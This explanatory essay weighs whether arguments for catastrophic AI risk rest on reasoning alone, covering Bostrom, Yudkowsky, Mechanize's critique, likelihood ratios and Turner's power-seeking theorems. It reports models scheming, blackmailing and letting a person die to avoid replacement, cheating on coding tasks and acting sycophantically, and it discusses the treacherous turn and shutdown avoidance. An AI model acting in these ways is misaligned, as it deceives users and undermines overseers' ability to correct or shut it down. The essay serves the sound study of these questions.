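# The charge that arguments for AI risk are armchair speculation

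## The classic arguments for AI risk and the complaint against them

The armchair charge is the criticism that arguments for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rest on reflection alone rather than evidence about real AI systems. Its usual targets are Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded a research institute devoted to the problem, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who long directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both published their best-known arguments before anyone had built a modern chatbot. They asked what a superintelligence would do, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and concluded that building one carelessly could well end in human extinction. For more than a decade, critics have replied that nobody can find this out just by thinking.

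How fair that is depends on what the arguments are, and on how much of them thinking can establish.

### The argument in premises

The version of the argument below is close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom defend, though no single text is canonical. The label after each premise marks it as a priori (argued by reasoning alone) or empirical.

1. *Intelligence explosion.* Once a machine surpasses people at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, until human intelligence is far behind. (A priori in its first step, empirical after that.)
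2. *Decisive advantage.* The first superintelligence could get so far ahead of everyone else that its goals settle the future. (Empirical.)
3. *Orthogonality.* Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (A priori.)
4. *Misalignment by default.* Unless its builders make a special effort, and the effort works, the first superintelligence will pursue something other than what they intend. (Empirical.)
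5. *Instrumental convergence.* Very different final goals favour the same means, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. (A priori as a claim about means, empirical as a forecast of behaviour.)
6. *Conclusion.* The default result of building a superintelligence is a catastrophe for humanity.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team. In a 1965 passage, which Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

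The first step follows from Good's definition, but the explosion does not. For example, if a first redesign adds ten points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes twenty. Bostrom treats the speed of the process as the effort and skill going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further, and no definition determines how that ratio behaves. A 2009 panel of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, considered the idea of an explosion and was sceptical.

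Orthogonality is the premise that people misread most often. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and argues that more or less any level of it could "in principle" be combined with more or less any final goal. The standard example is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Its intelligence would not by itself make it give up that goal. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire, but adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong.

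The orthogonality thesis can be defended without experiments because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not follow that the systems companies train will have dangerous goals, which is a claim about the world. Similarly, a keyboard can produce any string of letters, but that doesn't make the next message likely to be gibberish. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in a footnote, where he says the thesis does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

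Orthogonality does rule out the reply that intelligence guarantees decent values. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview, and did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) Orthogonality answers Mitchell if she means that intelligence guarantees decent values. She may instead mean that a machine made by people would probably pick up human values on the way, which orthogonality does not rule out.

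To argue that catastrophe is likely and not just possible, Bostrom needs the claim that a superintelligence would be misaligned by default, but he spends little space on it in the chapter of *Superintelligence* that assembles the argument. He writes that it is "technically a lot easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare, so without a special effort the first one may have some such goal. This was a claim about engineering that nobody had yet done in 2014. Swoboda and colleagues give a fuller reason when they reconstruct the argument. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, and a machine that takes a badly stated wish literally can ruin the person who made it, as King Midas was ruined by his wish for gold.

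### From odd goals to catastrophe

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first full statement of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that any system that seeks goals has reason to model its own workings and improve them. A self-improving system then has reason to clarify its goals and write them down as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. It will try to protect that function from tampering, since a future self with other goals would not serve its present ones. Finally, it has reason to protect itself and gather resources. Omohundro expected these "drives" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

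Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive". Most adults file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. His version of the thesis first claims that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. It then concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. A person can check the first claim by reasoning alone. The second applies only to agents that plan towards goals some way into the future, and finding out whether a given AI system does this requires examining the system. Bostrom also lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. The presence of rival superintelligences also complicates the case for acquiring resources, in ways that Bostrom says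 nobody fully understands.

Together, the classic arguments imply that a machine could endanger people without malice. Yudkowsky (2008) made this case in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, attributed the danger to competition for scarce resources and dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. Bostrom argues that people are made of useful atoms, depend on many more atoms to survive, and might get in the machine's way.

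Bostrom does not present the argument as a proof, and its conclusion is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" and a page later admits to "some loose ends in this reasoning". The preface says that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and that the book may well have missed some consideration that would overturn all of its conclusions. Bostrom still defends the book because the alternatives, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now, are substantially worse. The book is not sloppy either. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

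### Does the argument need deep learning?

None of the six steps mentions neural networks or any other way of building an AI. Some critics think this exposes a weakness in the argument. In George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator already worries that machines might repair and reproduce themselves and crowd out the human race. If a Victorian novelist could have this worry, the critics say, it can hardly rest on a technical understanding of deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's systems. But when Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares announced their 2025 book, they warned about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques.

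Defenders reply that the critics have run two quantities together:

P(catastrophe soon) = P(superintelligence soon) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence soon)

Rising test scores in deep learning can be enough to raise the first factor, while the second stays where general reasoning put it years ago. If, to use invented numbers, the second factor stays at 0.8 while the first rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the product rises from 0.08 to 0.56, even though no one has learned anything new about what goals superintelligences would have.

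That works as arithmetic, but it leaves the 0.8 open to challenge. Critics point out that a machine is not more dangerous just because it arrives early, so anyone whose second factor has risen along with deep learning must think this route is worse than the others. Some defenders do think so, because deep learning is on course to produce machines that can achieve goals without any theory of how to give them human values. On that account, deep learning matters mainly because it fails to remove an existing danger. The core case then doesn't depend on deep learning, but it still depends on some fact about how machines get their goals, and that fact is again misalignment by default.

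### The complaint since 2015

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence* that there was no "realistic path" from the systems of the day to the ones people feared. In his best-known remark, quoted at length in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years. Ng repeated the line in March 2016 but, as *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported, admitted that the worry might be apt some day. His complaint is mostly about timing, and that part now looks weak. His point about the missing path is stronger,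 because it concerns how to get from an imagined agent to the programs that engineers actually write.

In an October 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski urged a very strong initial suspicion of any argument that clever people should rearrange their lives around a machine apocalypse. He opened with the Manhattan Project physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and ended closer to agnosticism than to denial. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, was blunter in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, listing five assumptions behind the takeover story and finding no evidence for any of them. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, asked in 2023 what the testable hypothesis was and what would count against it.

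Much of the rest was name-calling. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collected many such phrases, including "pseudoscientific", "magical thinking" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the risk is severe, in turn likens the sceptics to people who deny climate change. But he concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about present systems, because the future systems do not exist yet and nobody can test them for safety.

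Hume, whose account of desire Bostrom borrowed, also gives the complaint its best philosophical support. He held that people learn what causes what from experience, never by inspecting the idea of the cause. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe" is a claim about cause and effect, so a Humean will distrust a method common among Yudkowsky's readers, who call themselves rationalists. They follow an argument step by step, attach probabilities, and accept the conclusion. Hume also warned against reasoning through too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

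Some evidence suggests that the dispute is mainly about causes and predictions, as a Humean would expect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. It then compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairings. Their conclusions conflicted in 82 per cent of these, but the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. They disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. Across all the topics in the interviews, the speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the extraction relied on language models, but the result suggests that a few more facts about today's products would not settle the dispute.

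### What "armchair" can mean

Calling an argument "armchair" describes how someone arrived at it but doesn't identify a false premise or a bad inference. In Cegłowski's own opening story, physicists used calculation, without a new experiment, to determine correctly whether the atmosphere would burn. But they had well-tested physics to calculate with. It is fair to ask whether anyone has a comparable theory of trained AI systems, and that question is more useful than whether an argument was made from an armchair.

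The word also runs together three claims that need different answers.

- **The arguments have no evidence behind them.** This is Kelly's complaint. It fails as soon as someone produces relevant evidence, even weak evidence.
- **They cannot be tested.** This is Andreessen's, and the AI startup Mechanize has since pressed a version of it. Here the fault is that the arguments are not falsifiable: no possible observation could show them wrong. A claim may have no evidence today and still be easy to test tomorrow, so Kelly could be right and Andreessen wrong.
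- **Reasoning from first principles predicts trained systems badly.** Ng's missing path points this way, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has objected along similar lines. This claim is itself empirical. It concerns the record of a method, and it could be true even if every one of the classic premises were testable and had something in its favour.

Bostrom anticipated part of this complaint. *Superintelligence* describes a future industry that sees its machines get safer as they get smarter, and concludes from "science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing" that the trend will continue. Bostrom argues that this conclusion is wrong, because an unfriendly AI clever enough to know it was being observed would behave as well as a friendly one until it was strong enough to stop doing so. He calls this the treacherous turn. It is a reasonable warning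 against trusting a clean record, but it also makes Andreessen's question feel urgent, because it rules out in advance the most natural evidence against the theory.

Critics can also be inconsistent. If they say that first-principles reasoning has predicted trained systems badly, they cannot also say that the same predictions are untestable, because they must have compared those predictions with results.

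## Whether the arguments lack evidence or cannot be tested

Mechanize wants eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy, and its critics say that this will destroy the world. Three of its founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replied in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares had published two months earlier, because it was the closest thing they could find to a standard statement of the case. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the book calls for a halt to the kind of work Mechanize does, and Yudkowsky and Soares work for an institute that depends on donors who share their fears.

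The book's central claim is that a superintelligence trained by methods like today's will have preferences that nobody chose and that people would not survive. Much of the support for this claim is an analogy with evolution. In the chapter that argues for it, Barnett and colleagues found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no research on real models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual murderous superintelligence as evidence, but they ask for a theory that predicts something about the weaker systems people already have. Nobody can test a theory in time if it predicts only what a superintelligence will do.

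Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain developments after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the problem long before language models appeared. Their critics say they foresaw neither these models nor how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, yet have always maintained that their theory was compatible with whatever happened.

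The charge that the theory cannot be tested is in some tension with the essay's other argument, that millions of people use AIs every day and almost never catch one plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory predicted such plotting and the prediction failed, then the theory can be tested. Perhaps the objection is that the theory's defenders loosened it after the failure, but the dates don't fit that story very well. Bostrom published the treacherous turn in 2014, so the idea that a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak predates today's friendly chatbots. Still, a theory that predicts good behaviour gains little support when AIs behave well.

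In the essay's best-known passage, a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone. Many possible goals would lead someone to share cookies, and perhaps most of them are not generous, but nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of murderous intent. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly AIs as a paranoid person would treat the coworker.

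The example shows that counting possible motives doesn't tell us how probable each one is, but it is weaker as an analogy for AI. People trust the coworker because they know a great deal about coworkers, including that very few are poisoners. The cookies would also be weaker evidence of generosity if someone had produced the coworker by repeatedly adjusting a brain until it made cookies, much as AI models are trained. The example leaves open how much of our knowledge of people carries over to a machine trained on their writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that quite a lot might, since a model trained on a vast amount of human text has to learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early.

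### Six incidents and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares had in fact offered some evidence, though not in the printed chapter. It is in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which the Mechanize essay quotes. They argue there that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary conditions, so only unusual conditions can tell them apart. They list six cases:

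- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, attempted blackmail and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models were willing to let a person die, or acted as if they were, to avoid being replaced.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
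- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is exactly what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and that it is evidence against the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice".

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was human and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They argue that the incidents therefore fit a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien ones, and that the incidents are also rare.

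The two sides compare the alien theory with different rivals, so their comparisons can both be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the theory that niceness is easy, and six embarrassing failures at large companies count against that theory. Mechanize compares it with the theory that models absorb human vices along with human virtues, and the same failures don't favor the alien theory over that one.

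Some of the evidence shows behavior that is harder to call human. S.K., a commenter who annotated the whole essay on the forum LessWrong, points to a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it. S.K. also asks how reassuring it would be if AIs did resemble people. If AIs have the drives people have, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from endorsing Nazism. That seems right, and it means that Mechanize can be right that AIs are not alien without showing that superintelligence would be safe. But the book would have to give up part of its claim to use this argument, because it predicts preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and human drives would overlap with ours a good deal.

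### What an incident is worth

A little probability theory helps here. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one theory is true than if its rival is. The rule for changing one's mind is:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts out 20 per cent confident in "alien drives" and 80 per cent confident in its rival. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented for illustration.

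| Observation | Probability if drives are alien | Probability on the rival theory | Confidence in alien drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly behaviour | 95% | 99% | about 19% |
| A bad incident | 5% | 1% | about 56% |
| A bad incident that both theories predict equally | 5% | 5% | 20% |

For the bad incident, the odds start at 20 to 80, or one to four. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of five gives five to four, a probability of about 56 per cent. In the last row the ratio is one, so the odds do not change, however shocking the incident is. Mechanize holds that the real incidents belong in that row or count against the alien theory.

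The change in the first row is small, but small changes add up. With these numbers, thirty-nine independent friendly observations cancel one bad incident and bring the figure back to 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as close to negligible evidence, calling language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies trained them to sound friendly. But anyone who counts an incident as support has to count its absence as evidence the other way, unless friendly behaviour is equally likely under both theories. In that case incidents must also be equally likely under both, because the two probabilities add up to one under each theory, and an incident would not be support either.

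But it matters a great deal whether the observations are independent. A million polite answers to ordinary questions are nearly the same observation repeated, because they all come from conditions close to those the model was trained in. The supplement's demand for unusual cases has merit for this reason. Mechanize's appeal to millions of daily users is much weaker than the number suggests, though it has some value because users do bring situations that nobody trained the model for.

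The strength of this evidence also depends on how hard people looked. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Claude appears so often in their list because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant tests. If researchers try thousands of scenarios and report the worst, they may well find troubling behaviour whichever theory is true, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to one. Finding no such behaviour in an equally determined search would count for more than finding none in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore modest evidence, contrary to the claim that there is none, and their strength depends on which rival theory is being considered.

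### Arguing ahead of the evidence

Some defenders think the demand for data is itself a mistake. In the 2024 dialogue *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesman for an investment scheme that is plainly a fraud. Every investor so far has received the promised return, so the spokesman presents himself as the empiricist and dismisses the doubters' account of where the money comes from as mere theory. Yudkowsky argues that "the returns will continue" is also a theory, because past observations cannot be used to predict what will happen under new conditions without an account of what produced them. On this view, an AI company that points to a record of well-behaved models is in the same position as the spokesman.

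This is hard to fault as a point about method. But the doubters in the dialogue know how such frauds work because many have collapsed before, and they could settle the matter by asking for the accounts. By contrast, nobody has seen a superintelligence go wrong. The dialogue defends the use of theory over a naive reading of the data, but leaves open whether the theory behind AI risk is any good.

Some defenders reply that a theory is only ever unfalsifiable relative to another theory. If "AI advances rapidly and then kills everyone" and "AI advances rapidly and then doesn't" predict the same things until the last moment, then neither can be tested against the other, and the optimist has no better claim to be scientific. These defenders also say that for years most people denied human-level AI was coming at all, and that the pessimists' testable prediction on that question has held up well.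 They object that the same people, having conceded this point, now complain that the rest of the theory can't be tested.

Critics answer that the two sides aren't always equally testable. If someone predicts that the world will end at some unspecified time, no uneventful day can refute them, but the end of the world would refute anyone who had denied it. Critics also say that anyone whose understanding of intelligence makes them 99 per cent certain of doom should be able to use it to predict something else that would happen sooner.

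The defenders are right that an observation can't favour either of two theories that predict it equally well, though if a theory gave catastrophe some chance of happening by now, its absence counts slightly against that theory. When the evidence favours neither theory, the conclusion depends on how confident one was to begin with, and a confidence of 99 per cent needs justification. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent, and says that nobody knows enough to go lower, doesn't need distinctive predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares do need them because they are close to certain, so the charge of untestability damages their book more than the general worry about AI risk.

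The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Mechanize. In a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, Hattiangadi says that the claim that AI will probably outsmart people by 2030 is baseless. Hattiangadi argues that nobody can list the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than us, since anyone who could would already have built one, and concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that the same argument would apply to every technology that does not exist yet, and so to economists' growth forecasts, which depend on future inventions.

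Häggström, a researcher at the same institute, takes his main example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to be dismissive, and Einstein and Szilard's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis, because no such weapon existed yet.

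This refutes Hattiangadi's argument as it stands. Not knowing how to build something is a reason to be unsure when it will arrive, but not a reason to be confident that it won't. The example is less useful as support for the classic arguments, because Einstein and Szilard were extrapolating from measurements. In 1933 Szilard had a definite mechanism, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and knocks out two more, each of which can do the same. Physicists had already measured how much energy nuclei hold, but Szilard did not yet know of an element that would behave this way. By the time of the letter, experimenters had split uranium and found that it gave off enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

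Good's intelligence explosion resembles Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Both describe a process that feeds itself if some quantity is large enough, and in Good's case nobody measured that quantity for decades. The claim that AI will be misaligned by default is harder to test, because it isn't clear what one would measure.

### The record on capabilities

The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that discussions of the threat from AI are "unmoored" from real AI and pile one dubious assumption on another, in remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", and suggested that any bets should be on verifiable predictions.

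Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responded to Pinker's predictions by revisiting his doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 exchange was about GPT-3, which could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Aaronson, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. Alexander had expected larger models to do better, and GPT-4 could count the trophies. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 Alexander could reply that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

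Pinker thinks intelligence is not a single power that can be increased indefinitely. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This could still be true, and it would matter for what a superintelligence could do, but it was a poor guide to what the next model would be able to do.

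Pinker was not alone in underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. An AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Williams (2026), who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon and transform everything at once, cites this against his own side in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He adds that a scenario the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for the years up to 2026 has proved surprisingly accurate.

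Some successful predictions are more impressive than others. In a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky treated proving the Riemann hypothesis as the sort of thing an AI could do. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved it. Few people would have made Yudkowsky's claim in 2007, but it was about what some AI could do, with no date, so no number of failures would have refuted it.

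Dated forecasts are easier to prove wrong, and some will soon be tested. *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, is a scenario with one ending in which an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker observes that Alexander and his co-authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks off, though he grants that their median dates were later. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's phrase for such odds, "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair in that there is no record of past extinctions to check the odds against. Valentine (2025), who belongs to the worried camp, proposed a rough test in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. If 2028 feels basically like mid-2025, Valentine wrote, people should seriously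 reconsider the focus on doom, though Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically like".

The evidence on the intelligence explosion has changed fastest. In December 2025, Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* compared the classic chain of premises with the record of the previous few years and found no sustained self-improvement. This was a reasonable report on 2025, but it was weak evidence against the premise, which concerns what happens once machines are good at designing machines, because they were not yet good at it. Eleven months later METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of Anthropic's models. Williams reports that it found the models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself.

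Good had no measurement like this. It provides some evidence for the first premise and shows that the premise can be tested. It doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen, since the gains could still level off.

### The record on motives

None of this shows what AI systems will want. The critics' case is strongest on this point, and Matthew Barnett made it two years before the Mechanize essay. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that the older texts had emphasized how hard it would be to state human values precisely enough for a machine, but that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. If stating those values was a large part of the problem, that part had turned out to be easy.

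Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, since it could know what people value without caring about it. The texts partly support this reply. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand that its programmers had meant something else but carry on because its goal was what they had written, not what they had meant.

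Part of Barnett's point still holds. A developer who can say "do what I mean" to a system that understands the meaning is better off than King Midas was. But the developer still has to get the system to act on that understanding. On another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has any idea how to make an AI robustly pursue one particular concept of its own, even if it has a perfectly good concept of goodness.

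Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, the sixth incident on their list, is that ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people's delusions even though it will explain, if asked, that one should not. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what is friendly without acting on it. They allow that the model may lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation, which would be a failure of competence. Or it may be pursuing something else, such as a certain kind of user satisfaction. The transcript looks the same either way, so deciding between these explanations requires an account of what training puts into a model.

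## Whether reasoning from first principles can predict trained AI systems

Dario Amodei doubts that anyone can work out what training puts into a model just by thinking about it, but he takes the danger seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses that appears overnight, and thought it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He runs a company that builds such systems, so it suits him to believe that careful companies can manage the risk.

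Amodei criticises a common argument for expecting AIs to seek power. According to this argument, a company trains a model on a huge variety of tasks, from writing apps to designing drugs. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns that power is generally worth having and seeks it in the real world in ways that harm people. Amodei thinks people who make this argument mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In his experience, clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out wrong, especially stories about how a model will generalise to situations unlike those it trained on.

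Amodei says one of the most important hidden assumptions is that a model pursues one narrow goal and cares only about results. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that a model picks up a range of humanlike characters, or personas, when it first learns from a vast amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and can also teach the model how to do its work, so it doesn't have to derive every method from a goal.

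Amodei accepts a weaker version of the worry. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent and some will be destructive, and that a very capable model with a behaviour of both kinds could threaten everyone. The model might have absorbed too many stories about AIs that rebel. It might decide that people deserve extermination for what they do to animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. Or it might simply have a power-hungry character, like people who enjoy being evil masterminds more than achieving their aims. Amodei denies that any of this makes catastrophe inevitable, or even probable "from first principles", but he thinks it makes the risk real.

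This version is easier to defend because it predicts less. It doesn't specify which behaviours will appear or how often, so almost no experiment would refute it. Anyone who finds Yudkowsky's theory unfalsifiable should have a similar objection to Amodei's, though Amodei is much less confident in his.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the weaker version obvious and Amodei's account of the stronger one a strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that pessimists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the arithmetic is easier, and that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz adds that power helps with any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and that even an agent guided by virtues or rules would see good reason to get more of it.

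Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals an AI has doesn't matter, but which goals it has matters a great deal. Adding a goal of making staples wouldn't change how dangerous the AI is, but adding a strong wish not to hurt people could. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that power is useful is much weaker than the claim needed to predict catastrophe, which is that an AI would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity.

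Mowshowitz replies that the messy psychology of today's models is a way of coping with their limitations. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. But this is a forecast about what training will do, and human experts are weak evidence for it, because a chess grandmaster with simple aims at the board can be as inconsistent as anyone else away from it.

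### Candy now or a choice later

A proof could answer the criticism that the power-seeking argument is vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, tries to provide one. The paper models the world as a finite set of states with moves between them. A reward function gives every state a score, and a policy is a rule for choosing moves. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions.

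Alexander Turner, who blogs as turntrout, explains the idea with sweets. An agent can take some candy now, which ends the game, or it can wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Add a nap to the things it can choose after waiting, so that there are four end states in all. Now draw the four rewards independently from one distribution, with no ties, and suppose that delay costs nothing. The agent should head for whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie behind the wait, so:

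P(waiting is optimal) = 3/4

If *n* end states can be reached by waiting, the probability that waiting is optimal is *n*/(*n* + 1), so with ninety-nine end states it would be optimal 99 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't have to like waiting or value options for their own sake. Waiting also brings more power in the sense just defined. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the candy is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three alternatives is worth 0.75 on average.

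The published theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Suppose the candy is worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing. This agent takes the candy. But there are four ways to shuffle those rewards among the end states, and in three of them the agent must wait to get the 10. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for every reward function in environments with the right symmetries: at least as many of its shufflings favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour power.

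Being switched off is like taking the candy, because it is a single state with no way out. If staying on leads to more end states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. Likewise, an optimal Pac-Man player would avoid an early death under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

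So part of the vague argument has been made precise and proved. The theorem also counters the criticism that fear of power-seeking AI comes from projecting human instincts onto machines, since the proof doesn't assume anything like a survival instinct. But the theorem is about optimal policies, and companies don't build AIs by rearranging rewards and computing the optimal policy.

### From random rewards to training

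Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can see in full, and even superhuman policies are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good rewards. The theorem does not establish when an agent that seeks power in the technical sense would take power from others.

Thorstad illustrates how much depends on the way one draws the diagram by replacing the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander around, counting sheep, but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps, then, engineers could remove the danger by offering agents Dreamland. Or perhaps a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

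The candy game has the same problem. If an agent that takes the candy can then choose among ten colours, each with its own random reward, taking the candy becomes optimal in ten cases out of thirteen. A defender can fairly reply that staying switched on opens up futures that differ in more important ways than colours of candy do. That seems true, but it is a claim about which differences the agent will care about, and the theorem was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

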